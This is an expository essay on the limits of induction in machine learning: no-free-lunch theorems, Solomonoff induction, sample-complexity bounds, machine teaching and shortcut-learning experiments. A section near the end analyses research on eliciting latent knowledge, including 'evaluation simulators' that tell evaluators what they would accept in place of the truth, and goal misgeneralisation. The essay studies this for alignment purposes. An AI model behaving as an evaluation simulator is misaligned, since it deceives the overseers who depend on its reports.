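Suppose there are N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k labels, and the learner has been given the complete correct function for each of the first m. We can treat each problem as a single input whose "label" is a whole function, so there are k^n possible labels. By the earlier proof, k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions fit those m functions, and they are divided equally among the k^n functions that might be correct for the next problem. A learner that had been given the right rule for a hundred earlier tasks with the eight kinds of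 photograph would still have 256 possible rules for the next task, each appearing in equally many of the remaining sequences.

Evolution doesn't remove the need for assumptions, even though it produced us from microbes that knew almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature is born computing one function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, the survivors' functions are split evenly among the nineteen possible answers to a new number on the fourth day. Only one in nineteen will survive that day, the same fraction as on the first day.

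Real evolution can do better because it did not start from an equal mixture of functions. Molecules form simple computing circuits more readily than complicated ones, so simple functions were more common from the beginning. On this account, the first bias came from physics and chemistry.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about statisticians, who have to choose a formal framework before they analyse anything. If they use a procedure to choose the framework, someone has to choose that procedure too. A learner that starts with the assumption that new tasks will resemble old ones can still learn a great deal from the old ones, and engineers rely on this when they pretrain a model. But past tasks alone cannot justify that assumption.

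### Does the equal count describe our world?

Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who said that treating every classification of the unseen cases as equally likely defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all methods do equally badly there. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that our world is full of structure, and that methods which exploit structure in general do best in it.

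Micah Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in 2024. They argued that real datasets tend to have low complexity and that machine learning models favor it, which is why one kind of model can do well in many fields. In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the co-authors, defended learners that can express almost any rule but have a soft preference for some over others. A soft preference avoids excluding the right rule from the start, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it prevents accidental fits only if it suits the problem.

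Wolpert agrees that functions aren't all weighted equally in the real world, but he doesn't think this helps anyone defend a particular method, because the unequal weights might favour a different one. Across all possible weightings, as many favour one method as favour its rival.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't accept that the defender has to answer this. Counting all possible weightings equally needs as much justification as the original equal count did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability that the universe presents us with one learning problem rather than another.

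I think the critics are right about the averages, but their reply does not refute a weaker result, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald state without averages. For every method that goes by the data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. To check this for a given training set, we can choose a function that agrees with the training labels and contradicts the method's answers everywhere else. If this function is the true one, the method gets every unseen input wrong, while a "method" that always returns this function, whatever data it receives, gets them all right.

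Even if the world has plenty of structure, someone has to specify which structure a learner should assume, and a learner suited to that structure will fail on problems that lack it. Goldblum and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why current models succeed. But their evidence is that such models have succeeded so far, and expecting them to succeed on new problems assumes that past tasks are a guide to new ones.

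### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that the no-free-lunch theorems misdescribe standard methods. The theorems treat a method as something that takes in data and returns a hypothesis, but many standard methods also take in a model. The user chooses this model, usually a hypothesis class, to express what she already believes about the problem. The method does not need a bias that suits every problem, because the user supplies one for each problem.

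This idea comes from philosophers who think Hume made a logical error. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Similarly, every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but they needn't all rely on the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor predicting a patient's recovery and a miner predicting the colour of an emerald rely on different, more modest beliefs, which they may be able to defend separately.

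Once the model is fixed, some methods are better than others. Empirical risk minimisation, the simplest standard method, picks the hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the examples come independently from the same source as later cases, and there are enough of them for the size of the class, its choice will on average be nearly as good as the best hypothesis available. The reverse method, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, ends up close to the worst. Similar reasoning favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that these opposites are equally justified.

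Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type hold the true function fixed and describe how often a training set would mislead the learner, whereas a researcher has one training set and wants to know about the true function. He maintains that such guarantees can't be used to compare methods on unseen inputs without assuming something about which functions are likely. This objection doesn't undermine a guarantee that is explicitly relative to a model, but it limits what a researcher can learn from it if she has no confidence in her model.

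Such a guarantee also does not ensure that the learner finds the intended concept. If the class contains both "tank" and "sun" and the photographs fit both rules, empirical risk minimisation can return either one, and the guarantee still holds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their reply leaves the user to justify the model, and that if she appeals to earlier evidence, she needs further assumptions to interpret it. They conclude that machine learning has no special problem here beyond the old problem of induction. They also concede that their separation of method from model is much more contentious for deep neural networks, where nobody has written down a clear model to defend.

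### Simplicity as the missing assumption

People who prefer f(x) = x to the cubic usually say it is simpler. The preference for the simplest explanation that fits is called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Simplicity is the leading candidate for a single assumption that could serve for all problems, if one exists.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff expressed Occam's razor as a formula. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives every computer program that makes predictions a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner predicts with a weighted average of all the programs and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well so far. It excludes no pattern that a program can compute, but it needs more evidence before it settles on a complicated one.

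Its main guarantee has a short proof. Let p be the probability that one particular program, of length L, gave to the data that actually arrived. Let q be the probability that the weighted average gave to the same data. The average includes this program with weight 2^(−L), so q is at least 2^(−L) × p. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

log(1/q) ≤ log(1/p) + L

The logarithm of 1/p measures a predictor's loss, or how badly it did, in bits. For example, a predictor that gave a probability of 1/2 to each of ten outcomes that occurred loses 10 bits. The inequality means that Solomonoff induction loses at most L bits more than the program does. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the weather well, Solomonoff induction will lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program, even over a billion days.

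No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. The formula also does not refute the no-free-lunch theorems. Most functions have no short program, and Solomonoff induction does no better than guessing on those. Wolpert says such attempted refutations merely assume a particular weighting of the possible functions, and the weights 2^(−L) are clearly such an assumption.

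### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other if we add an interpreter, a program that translates between them. The shortest descriptions of a rule in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. This difference doesn't grow with the data, so the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough data.

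*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that for any finite set of data, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, a language can be designed that ranks those hypotheses by simplicity in any order. For example, a language could have a single symbol for the cubic g and be able to write f(x) = x only as g(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). We can't dismiss this language as more complicated than ours, because someone who starts from it would need an interpreter for ours. Goodman made the same point with "grue", which is complicated only for people who start from "green".

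Ebtekar and colleagues accept this criticism and propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. They judge how accessible a method is given all the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. *Hamlet* is a long text, but a person with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the title. Their version of Solomonoff induction still favours short programs, but it lets each program look things up in anything available from the vantage point, including software, stored data and other programming languages.

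They use this to answer the puzzle about the cubic. A program can easily settle on f(x) = x after seeing only that f(4) = 4, but it has no accessible way to single out g until it has seen all three examples, because describing g takes about as much information as the examples contain. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than their version only if its code contains information about the data that isn't available from the vantage point. For instance, a program containing next year's share prices would do better, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

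The guarantee is only comparative, as they acknowledge: no realistic alternative would be much more accurate, but the predictions could still be inaccurate. It also leaves out computing time, so a practical program could fall far short of the ideal. And it doesn't restore a single standard of simplicity, because two learners with different information can both follow the proposal correctly and still rank the same rules differently. I don't see this as a defect, but it means we can't use accessibility to determine which rule is simpler in itself. Ebtekar and colleagues also name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg among those who dispute Solomonoff induction's standing as the ideal for all induction.

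Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a more modest version of Occam's razor that applies to hypothesis classes, not individual hypotheses. A class is simple in his sense if it can fit only a limited variety of labels, and a simpler class comes with better guarantees that a rule that does well on the examples will do well later. This is a reason to prefer the 361 straight lines to the 130,321 polynomials, but not to the 361 functions that begin x^3 − 4x^2, which can fit just as limited a variety of labels. Sterkenburg leaves the choice between those two classes of 361 to the user's prior knowledge, and I can't see how any mathematical argument could settle it.

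### When the simple rule is the wrong one

Simplicity is a more plausible assumption about nature than about what a teacher means. With the sunny tank photographs, a learner that prefers short programs will classify by brightness, because adding up pixel values takes far less code than recognising a tank from any angle.

To see how strong this preference could be, suppose the brightness program takes 200 bits and the tank program 10,200. Solomonoff induction then starts with odds of 2^10,000 to 1 in favour of brightness. Photographs that fit both rules leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

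Suppose that one photograph in a thousand is an exception to the brightness rule, such as a tank under cloud. A program that uses the rule can still fit the data by listing the exceptions, and picking out one photograph in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The tank program becomes shorter only after about a thousand exceptions, or about a million photographs. Solomonoff induction will eventually favor the tank program, but only if there are exceptions.

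The result changes if the learner starts with more information. Suppose it can use a network that already recognises vehicles, so that a program for "tank" needs only 300 bits, most of them to call that network. The gap is now 100 bits, and about ten exceptions, or ten thousand photographs, are enough to close it.

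## Proofs about what more examples can and cannot settle

Restricting a learner to a limited class of rules makes it possible to calculate how many examples it needs. The usual standard, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, is that the learner should have a high probability of finding an approximately correct rule. For many classes, a modest number of examples is enough to meet this standard. Other proofs identify questions that no number of examples of a given kind can settle.

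### How many random examples are enough

The simplest result has a short proof. Suppose the hypothesis class H contains |H| rules, including the correct one. The examples come independently from a single source, and the learner picks any rule in H that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the cases from that source.

A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

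m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose photographs differ in ten yes-or-no features instead of three, and the learner considers only "and" rules, such as "tank and no snow". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 rules. If we want a 95 per cent chance of a rule that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of cases, ε and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 280 examples. Any particular rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of cases has less than one chance in 1.7 million of fitting all 280.

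The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class, so doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples. Reducing the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent adds 92. Halving the permitted error rate adds the most, because it doubles the total.

Ten features give 1,024 distinct inputs, so a learner that considers every possible rule has 2^1024 to choose from. The formula then gives 14,256 examples, almost fourteen times the number of inputs. That figure is cautious, since about 3,070 random examples will on average cover 95 per cent of the inputs if all are equally likely. But the learner would then be right about those inputs only because it had already seen their labels. It would be guessing on the remaining 5 per cent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

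Many learners choose from infinitely many rules, so counting rules doesn't work for them. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted labellings instead. For example, a line through the centre of a sheet of paper can label N points on the sheet, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If no two points are in line with the centre, the line passes each point twice as it turns through a full circle and changes one label each time, so it can produce 2N different labellings. Adding a point raises the number to 2N + 2. Each of the original 2N labellings can be extended to the new point in at least one way, so exactly two of them must allow either label. Those two are a fraction 1/N of the original labellings, which is a tenth with ten examples and a hundredth with a hundred.

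Points with many features need more examples. When the number of features d is large, the new label is almost always open until the learner has about 2d examples, and it is still open half the time at 3d. The pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, however, so a photograph with a million pixels varies in far fewer than a million ways. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data that vary in far fewer ways than they have features. For signals with only a few nonzero entries, for instance, the number of possible labellings depends on how many entries are nonzero, not on the signal's length.

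### Good results on the same kind of case

The error rate ε in the formula is an average over cases from the source that supplied the examples, so the guarantee covers only new cases from that source. A learner that picks "sun" from the army's photographs still satisfies it.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the mixture of cases changes by a known amount. If no kind of case becomes more than w times as common as it was in training, a rule with an error rate of ε in training has an error rate of at most w × ε after the change. Suppose the rule "sun" fails only on photographs of tanks under cloud, which make up one in a thousand training photographs. If they later make up half of all photographs, they are 500 times as common, and the rule's error rate rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent. For a kind of case that never appeared in training, no value of w is large enough, so the calculation gives no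 limit on the error rate.

### Choosing the examples

Random examples are often wasteful. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a tenth of a degree, and knows it is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the laboratory tests random temperatures, it learns only that the answer lies between the hottest test the glue survived and the coolest one it failed. Narrowing that gap enough takes about 1,000 tests.

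A laboratory that uses each result to choose the next test can start at 50 degrees, then try 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Ten tests shrink the range by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. This is active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that people label for it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, in general, finding a threshold with error ε takes a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε, but a number of chosen examples proportional only to log(1/ε).

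A teacher who already knows the temperature can convey it as precisely as they want with just two examples, one just below it and one just above. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this comparison to introduce its subject, the design of training examples by a teacher who knows the answer.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how much a teacher can help in other classes of rules. The teaching dimension of a class is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out the intended rule, whichever rule in the class it is. The examples must work for every learner that considers only rules that are in the class and fit the examples. Without that condition, teacher and learner could agree in advance that photograph 17 stands for rule 17, and a single example would always be enough.

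Rules that join features with "and" are an example of this. The original three features allow 3^3 = 27 such rules. Six of them, including "tank", "sun" and "tank and sun", fit the army's photographs of sunny tanks and cloudy woods. A teacher can convey "tank" with three photographs.

| Photograph | Label | "And" rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| tank, no sun, no snow | yes | 8 |
| tank, sun, snow | yes | 2: "tank" and "always yes" |
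| no tank, no sun, no snow | no | 1: "tank" |

The two positive photographs differ in everything except the tank, so no rule that depends on sun or snow can fit both. The negative photograph differs from the first one only in the tank, so it shows that the rule depends on the tank. Goldman and Kearns prove that this method uses as few examples as possible. A rule that uses r of the n features takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if it uses all of them. With ten features, a teacher never needs more than 11 examples to identify the rule exactly, whereas the 280 random examples only make it probable that the learner finds an approximately correct rule.

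A learner that has to ask its own questions may need far more than 11. Some "and" rules fix all ten features and so give "yes" for only one of the 1,024 possible inputs. If the learner starts with no positive example, it may get "no" 1,023 times before it knows which input that is. If a teacher gives it one positive example, it can find the rule with ten questions, by changing each feature of that example one at a time and asking whether the answer changes.

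Finding the smallest set of examples can be hard for the teacher. Goldman and Kearns show that, for an arbitrary list of rules, this problem is equivalent to the minimum cover problem, which has no known fast solution. The teacher can get a good approximation by choosing, at each step, the example that eliminates the most remaining rival rules.

### What the teacher has to know about the learner

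If the class contains every possible rule, even the best teacher has to show all 1,024 inputs, because each example shows only the label of its own input. Yet people convey complicated ideas with a few examples. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) describes someone who is told that dollars, euros and yen are examples of a concept and deutschmarks are not. Most people would conclude that the concept is currencies now in use, although endless other rules fit.

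Their explanation is that the teacher and learner share a preference for some rules over others. The teacher can stop giving examples once the learner prefers the intended rule to any other that still fits, without ruling out the rest. If a learner's first choice is "sun" and its second is "tank", one photograph of a tank under a cloudy sky is enough to teach it "tank".

Hernández-Orallo and Telle apply this to the class of all computer programs, with a learner that prefers shorter ones. They find that the average number of examples needed can be small if the teacher also mostly teaches concepts that have short programs. No computer can carry out the full method. Adding a penalty for computing time makes the learner computable, but not the teacher. Both are computable for finite-state machines, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory.

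A teacher who misjudges the learner's preference can mislead it with correct examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to data but pulls its slope towards zero. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the rule y = 2x and gives one correct example, x = 1, y = 2. If the strength of this pull is set to 1, the learner's slope is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. To produce a slope of 2 with a single example at x = 1, the teacher has to give the false value y = 4. More correct data also nearly removes the error, since a hundred copies of the original example give a slope of 1.98.

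### When a single mistake is very costly

An average error rate is a poor guide when one mistake could do more harm than all the others combined. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* discusses such a case. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training a machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then giving what it had learned to a more powerful machine as its goal. Yudkowsky objected that the powerful machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, because nothing in the training examples distinguished these faces from happy people.

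Guarantees based on random samples don't answer this objection. The training photographs would include no molecular faces, so the machine's error rate on photographs like these can't be used to predict what it would do once it could make molecular faces.

Online learning has a guarantee that holds wherever the cases come from. The learner predicts an answer, finds out the correct one, and goes on to the next case. If it always gives the answer that most of the rules still fitting the earlier cases give, every mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. Starting from the 59,049 "and" rules, it can make at most 15 mistakes before only the correct rule is left, even if an opponent picks the cases. When no rule in the class is perfect, similar methods can ensure that the learner's mistakes exceed those of the best rule by a number that grows no faster than the square root of the number of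 cases.

However, the limit of 15 applies only to the total number of mistakes, which could happen at any time. The learner could make three mistakes in its first week and the fourth ten years later, when it first has to decide about molecular faces. It would get the correct answer only after acting. For a learner that considers all 2^1024 rules, the limit is 1,024 mistakes, so it could be wrong once about every input.

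A learner can avoid this by finding cases on which the remaining rules disagree and having a person settle them before it acts. If it acts only when all the remaining rules agree, it never makes a mistake, provided the correct rule is in the class and the person always answers correctly. This method comes closest to what Yudkowsky's case requires, and it also shows when the learner is uncertain.

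The difficulty is how many questions the learner has to ask. If each question eliminates half of the remaining rules, 16 are enough to identify one rule among 59,049. But some classes can't be halved this way. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one rule gives "yes" for every input and each of the others gives "no" for a single input of its own. If "always yes" is correct, each question eliminates only one other rule, so with 1,024 inputs the learner has to ask 1,024 questions. A teacher would also need 1,024 examples. If we remove "always yes" from the class, a teacher can convey any of the remaining rules with one example, the input for which that rule gives "no".

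Random examples are easily enough to learn this class if only a low average error rate matters. If the inputs are equally likely, a rule that misses one exception is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But a low average error rate is not enough when the missed exception is a serious mistake, like the molecular smiley face. Learners that consider all short computer programs have the same problem on a larger scale, since almost any rule has variants that differ from it on one input and take only a little more code. A learner that ignored these variants because they are more complicated would ask far fewer questions, but it would no longer be guaranteed to avoid the serious mistake.

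### Settling on the right answer eventually

A more lenient standard drops the limit on the number of examples and requires only that the learner eventually find the correct rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces this approach to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in 1967. The learner sees one example after another and names a rule each time. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the correct rule, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

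This standard supports an argument for "green" over "grue" that doesn't depend on which word is simpler. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they turn out blue from some unknown date. Someone who predicts green until they see a blue emerald will settle on the truth in either case, while someone who keeps predicting that the change is about to come will never settle if all emeralds are green. Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to agree. But the argument depends on which possibilities are considered, and philosophers have constructed other sets of possibilities for which it favours "grue".

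Gold's best-known result concerns a learner that hears only correct sentences of a language. If the language could be any finite set of sentences or one particular infinite set, say "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, no learner can succeed with all of these languages. In the proof, a speaker repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a", as it eventually must if it is to learn that language. The speaker then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the language with just those two, then adds "aaa", and so on forever. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

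The problem disappears if the learner is also told which strings are not sentences. It can then go through a list of all the candidate languages and always name the first one that fits the examples so far. Eventually the examples rule out every wrong language listed before the right one, and from then on the learner names the right one. This works for any class of rules that a computer can list and check. Adding negative examples can therefore make a concept identifiable when even an endless supply of positive examples would not.

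### Honest answers and acceptable ones

Even a learner that gets both kinds of example, and can ask for more, depends on people who know the right answers. An engineer can check a short program for faults but will miss some in a long one, and people often most want a capable AI system to answer the questions whose answers they can't check themselves. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. A fact is latent for people if they can't observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. The aim is to train a system to report what it believes, including about facts that are latent for its developers.

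In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the obvious method, rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of their mistakes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a certain type, a sufficiently capable system with enough information to work out the truth is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers who can tell which answers are true can therefore reward honesty in such a system by rewarding true answers.

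Problems arise in cases the developers can't judge. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer trains a system to classify programs as correct or incorrect. Suppose all her training labels are right, but a program with a well-hidden fault would later fool her. A system could fit her labels either by reporting whether each program is correct or by predicting how she would label it. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does the second an evaluation simulator.

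| Program | Does it work? | Engineer's verdict | Honest, capable system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound program (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| obvious fault (in training) | no | no | no | no |
| hidden fault (after training) | no | yes | no | yes |

This is the tank problem again, with "the engineer would accept it" in place of "sun". Photographs taken on a cloudy day would have exposed the sun rule, but the engineer can't correctly label programs with hidden faults, because she doesn't know which programs have them.

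The formal argument uses a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a graph whose arrows show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. A distribution shift is a change in the probabilities attached to the graph. Training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival goal if exactly the same behaviour is best for both under every distribution the developers use. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every behaviour that is best for the rival goal does very badly by the intended one.

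A system could do whatever is best for the rival goal under every distribution. Because training is ambiguous, its behaviour during training would also be best for the intended goal, so it would earn the highest possible reward. If the training method may produce any system that earns the highest reward, it may produce this one. Outside training, the system would remain capable but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have produced it in trained agents.

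The theorem about honesty applies this argument to two goals: saying what is true and saying what the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the training examples fit both goals. The goals diverge if she makes mistakes under some other distribution, and training may have produced an evaluation simulator, a model that says what she would accept.

Labelling harder programs can make things worse. Suppose the engineer always overlooks a fault that appears only in leap years, and the training data includes programs with that fault. A system that has learned this gets more reward by calling those programs correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this way, every system that gets the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are much less serious. If she mislabels 3 per cent of programs unpredictably,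 the correct label is still the best guess of the label she will give.

### How much the impossibility theorem rules out

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy "depends only on agent behaviour and with certainty produces an honest agent". The words "with certainty" make this easier to prove, because a method that produced an honest system 999,999 times in a million would still fail the requirement. Valiant's standard allows a small chance of failure, δ, and the theorem does not rule out that developers could meet a similar standard for honesty. It also does not give the probability of getting an honest agent or an evaluation simulator, so evaluation simulators could be very rare or almost universal.

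The theorem also requires the training strategy to be indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, a condition that this sentence in the abstract leaves out. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two systems if it may produce either of them "for all the developers know". The conclusion that it may produce an evaluation simulator is therefore close to the premise. The proof adds that an evaluation simulator is among the systems that do equally well, even when every label is right.

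The conclusion doesn't follow without indifference. The theorem doesn't exclude a training procedure that uses feedback on behaviour alone but always arrives at an honest system among those with equal rewards, because such a procedure isn't indifferent. An actual training method's inductive bias might favour honesty, for instance if a network already represents whether a program works and only has to report it. It might equally favour simulation if the network has learned a lot in pretraining about what engineers say. We can't determine which is more common by mathematics alone.

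The condition describes the developers' present position fairly well, because they can't prove which way the bias goes. A developer who sees perfect scores on programs she can check can't conclude from those scores alone that the system will be honest about the programs she can't check. She needs another reason, such as knowledge of the method's bias or evidence from inside the network.

Developers might try to remove the ambiguity by planting hidden faults in sound programs. They would then know the right labels even where an ordinary engineer would be fooled, so a system that predicted the engineer's answers would lose reward. But a system could still learn to predict the answers of someone who knew about all the planted faults, and it would fail only on faults that the developers had neither planted nor noticed. Each improvement in the evaluator reduces the number of cases on which the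 honest system and the simulator differ, but the theorem applies as long as any remain.

The theorem doesn't contradict economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. A trained system usually gets no reward for its answer to a user's question, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

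The paper also assumes that the system represents the world using the same variables as the developers, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world. These assumptions make the developers' task easier than it really is, so dropping them would be unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee.

### Questions that complete data would not settle

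Someone who found the hidden fault could tell the honest system from the evaluation simulator. In other problems, the candidates would produce the same data in every possible case, so no data of that kind could tell them apart.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what a person wants from what she does. The goal is to find a reward function, a score for each outcome, that makes her behaviour at least as good as any alternative. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many functions always qualify. Suppose she chooses tea over coffee every morning. Tea might be worth 1 to her and coffee 0, or tea 100 and coffee 1. Both might even be worth 0, since tea would then be as good a choice as coffee. Watching her choose tea on a thousand more mornings wouldn't show which function is right, although they predict different things about how far she would walk for a cup.

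Offering her different choices, such as a long walk to the tea shop, would narrow the possibilities, but only on the assumption that she chooses what is best for her. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 what happens without it. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. More generally, let R be a person's reward function and P her way of choosing, so that her behaviour is P(R). Define another way of choosing, Q, by the rule Q(R) = P(−R). Then

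Q(−R) = P(R)

so a person who wants the exact opposite, and chooses in the opposite way, behaves identically in every situation. An observer who had a complete record of everything she would ever do, in any circumstances, still couldn't tell the two apart.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either. Reversing both the sign of R and the way she chooses takes only a few extra bits of code, so the two explanations are almost the same length. A third explanation, in which she wants nothing and just has these habits, may be shorter than both because it doesn't have to describe her wants. An observer therefore needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to wants, such as that a player who groans after a move has just made a mistake.

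A similar problem arises when a program has to discover what varies in a collection of images without any labels. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, determine each image. They might be the size of an object and its brightness, each measured from its average and following a bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as a and b. Each mixes size with brightness, but a program could use them to describe every image just as well. Both descriptions predict the same collection of images, so even an unlimited number of images couldn't show that people would regard a and b as the real factors.

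Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this also holds beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many mixed alternatives generate the same data. Their proof lets the program combine the factors in any way. Under stricter assumptions, unlabelled data are enough to recover the factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. This works if each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, there are at least as many distinct measurements as factors, and at most one factor follows a normal distribution.

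## Experiments that train networks and agents on ambiguous data

Researchers can prove mathematically that several rules fit the training data, but not which of them a particular network will learn. To find out, they deliberately make training examples in which two cues always point to the same label, train a network on them, and then test it on examples where the cues disagree. Its answers reveal its inductive bias. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position came from a small experiment of this kind.

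### The easier of two cues

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. From these they picked training sets in which two features always went together (for example, every triangle might be red) and trained two standard image networks on them. They tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the activity inside the trained networks.

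When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained network, and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read than texture. Untrained networks with random weights already showed the same order of colour, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network is a low-compute way to predict which features it will use after training.

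A network may not base its answers on everything a classifier can read from it, so a second experiment tested directly which cues the network relied on. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue that a weighted sum could detect. The other 16 contained a hard cue with the same form as "tank or snow, but not both", which no weighted sum can detect. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was nearly useless, which shows that it could learn the hard cue. But once the easy cue matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network relied mainly on that. If the two cues err independently, the hard one is right in about 69 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so the network was giving up accuracy by relying on the easy one.

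Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) report a more extreme result in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two labels. The simplest cue needs one cut, with positive numbers meaning "yes" and negative numbers "no". In a harder cue, called a 5-slab, the "yes" and "no" regions alternate along the number line in five bands, so a learner needs four cuts. Each example had one simple cue and 49 of these harder ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to get every label right.

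To find out which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a cue among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slabs at once changed neither accuracy nor confidence, whether there were 49 slabs or 249. When the simple cue was removed from the training data, the networks learned the slabs and got everything right.

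A repeat of the test used images that each paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to classify the images by the digit alone, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their answers. One of these networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

In the most surprising experiment, the simple cue was right only 95 per cent of the time, while each of the slabs, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. They scored between 98 and almost 100 per cent on their training examples, probably because they had memorised most of the exceptions. A search over the usual training settings didn't help. Combining several networks didn't help either, because each had learned the same cue.

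Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer of units between input and output, trained on a simple cue, a 3-slab and many columns of noise. The weights on the simple cue grow large, while those on the slab hardly change from their initial values. This is likely because training changes weights in response to errors. The network learns the simple cue quickly, and once it uses that cue, few errors remain to change the weights on the slab.

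### Reliable cues and available ones

So far, "easy" has meant two things, easy to read from an untrained network and separable with few cuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with two quantities that an experimenter can set separately. These are predictivity, which is how often a cue matches the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

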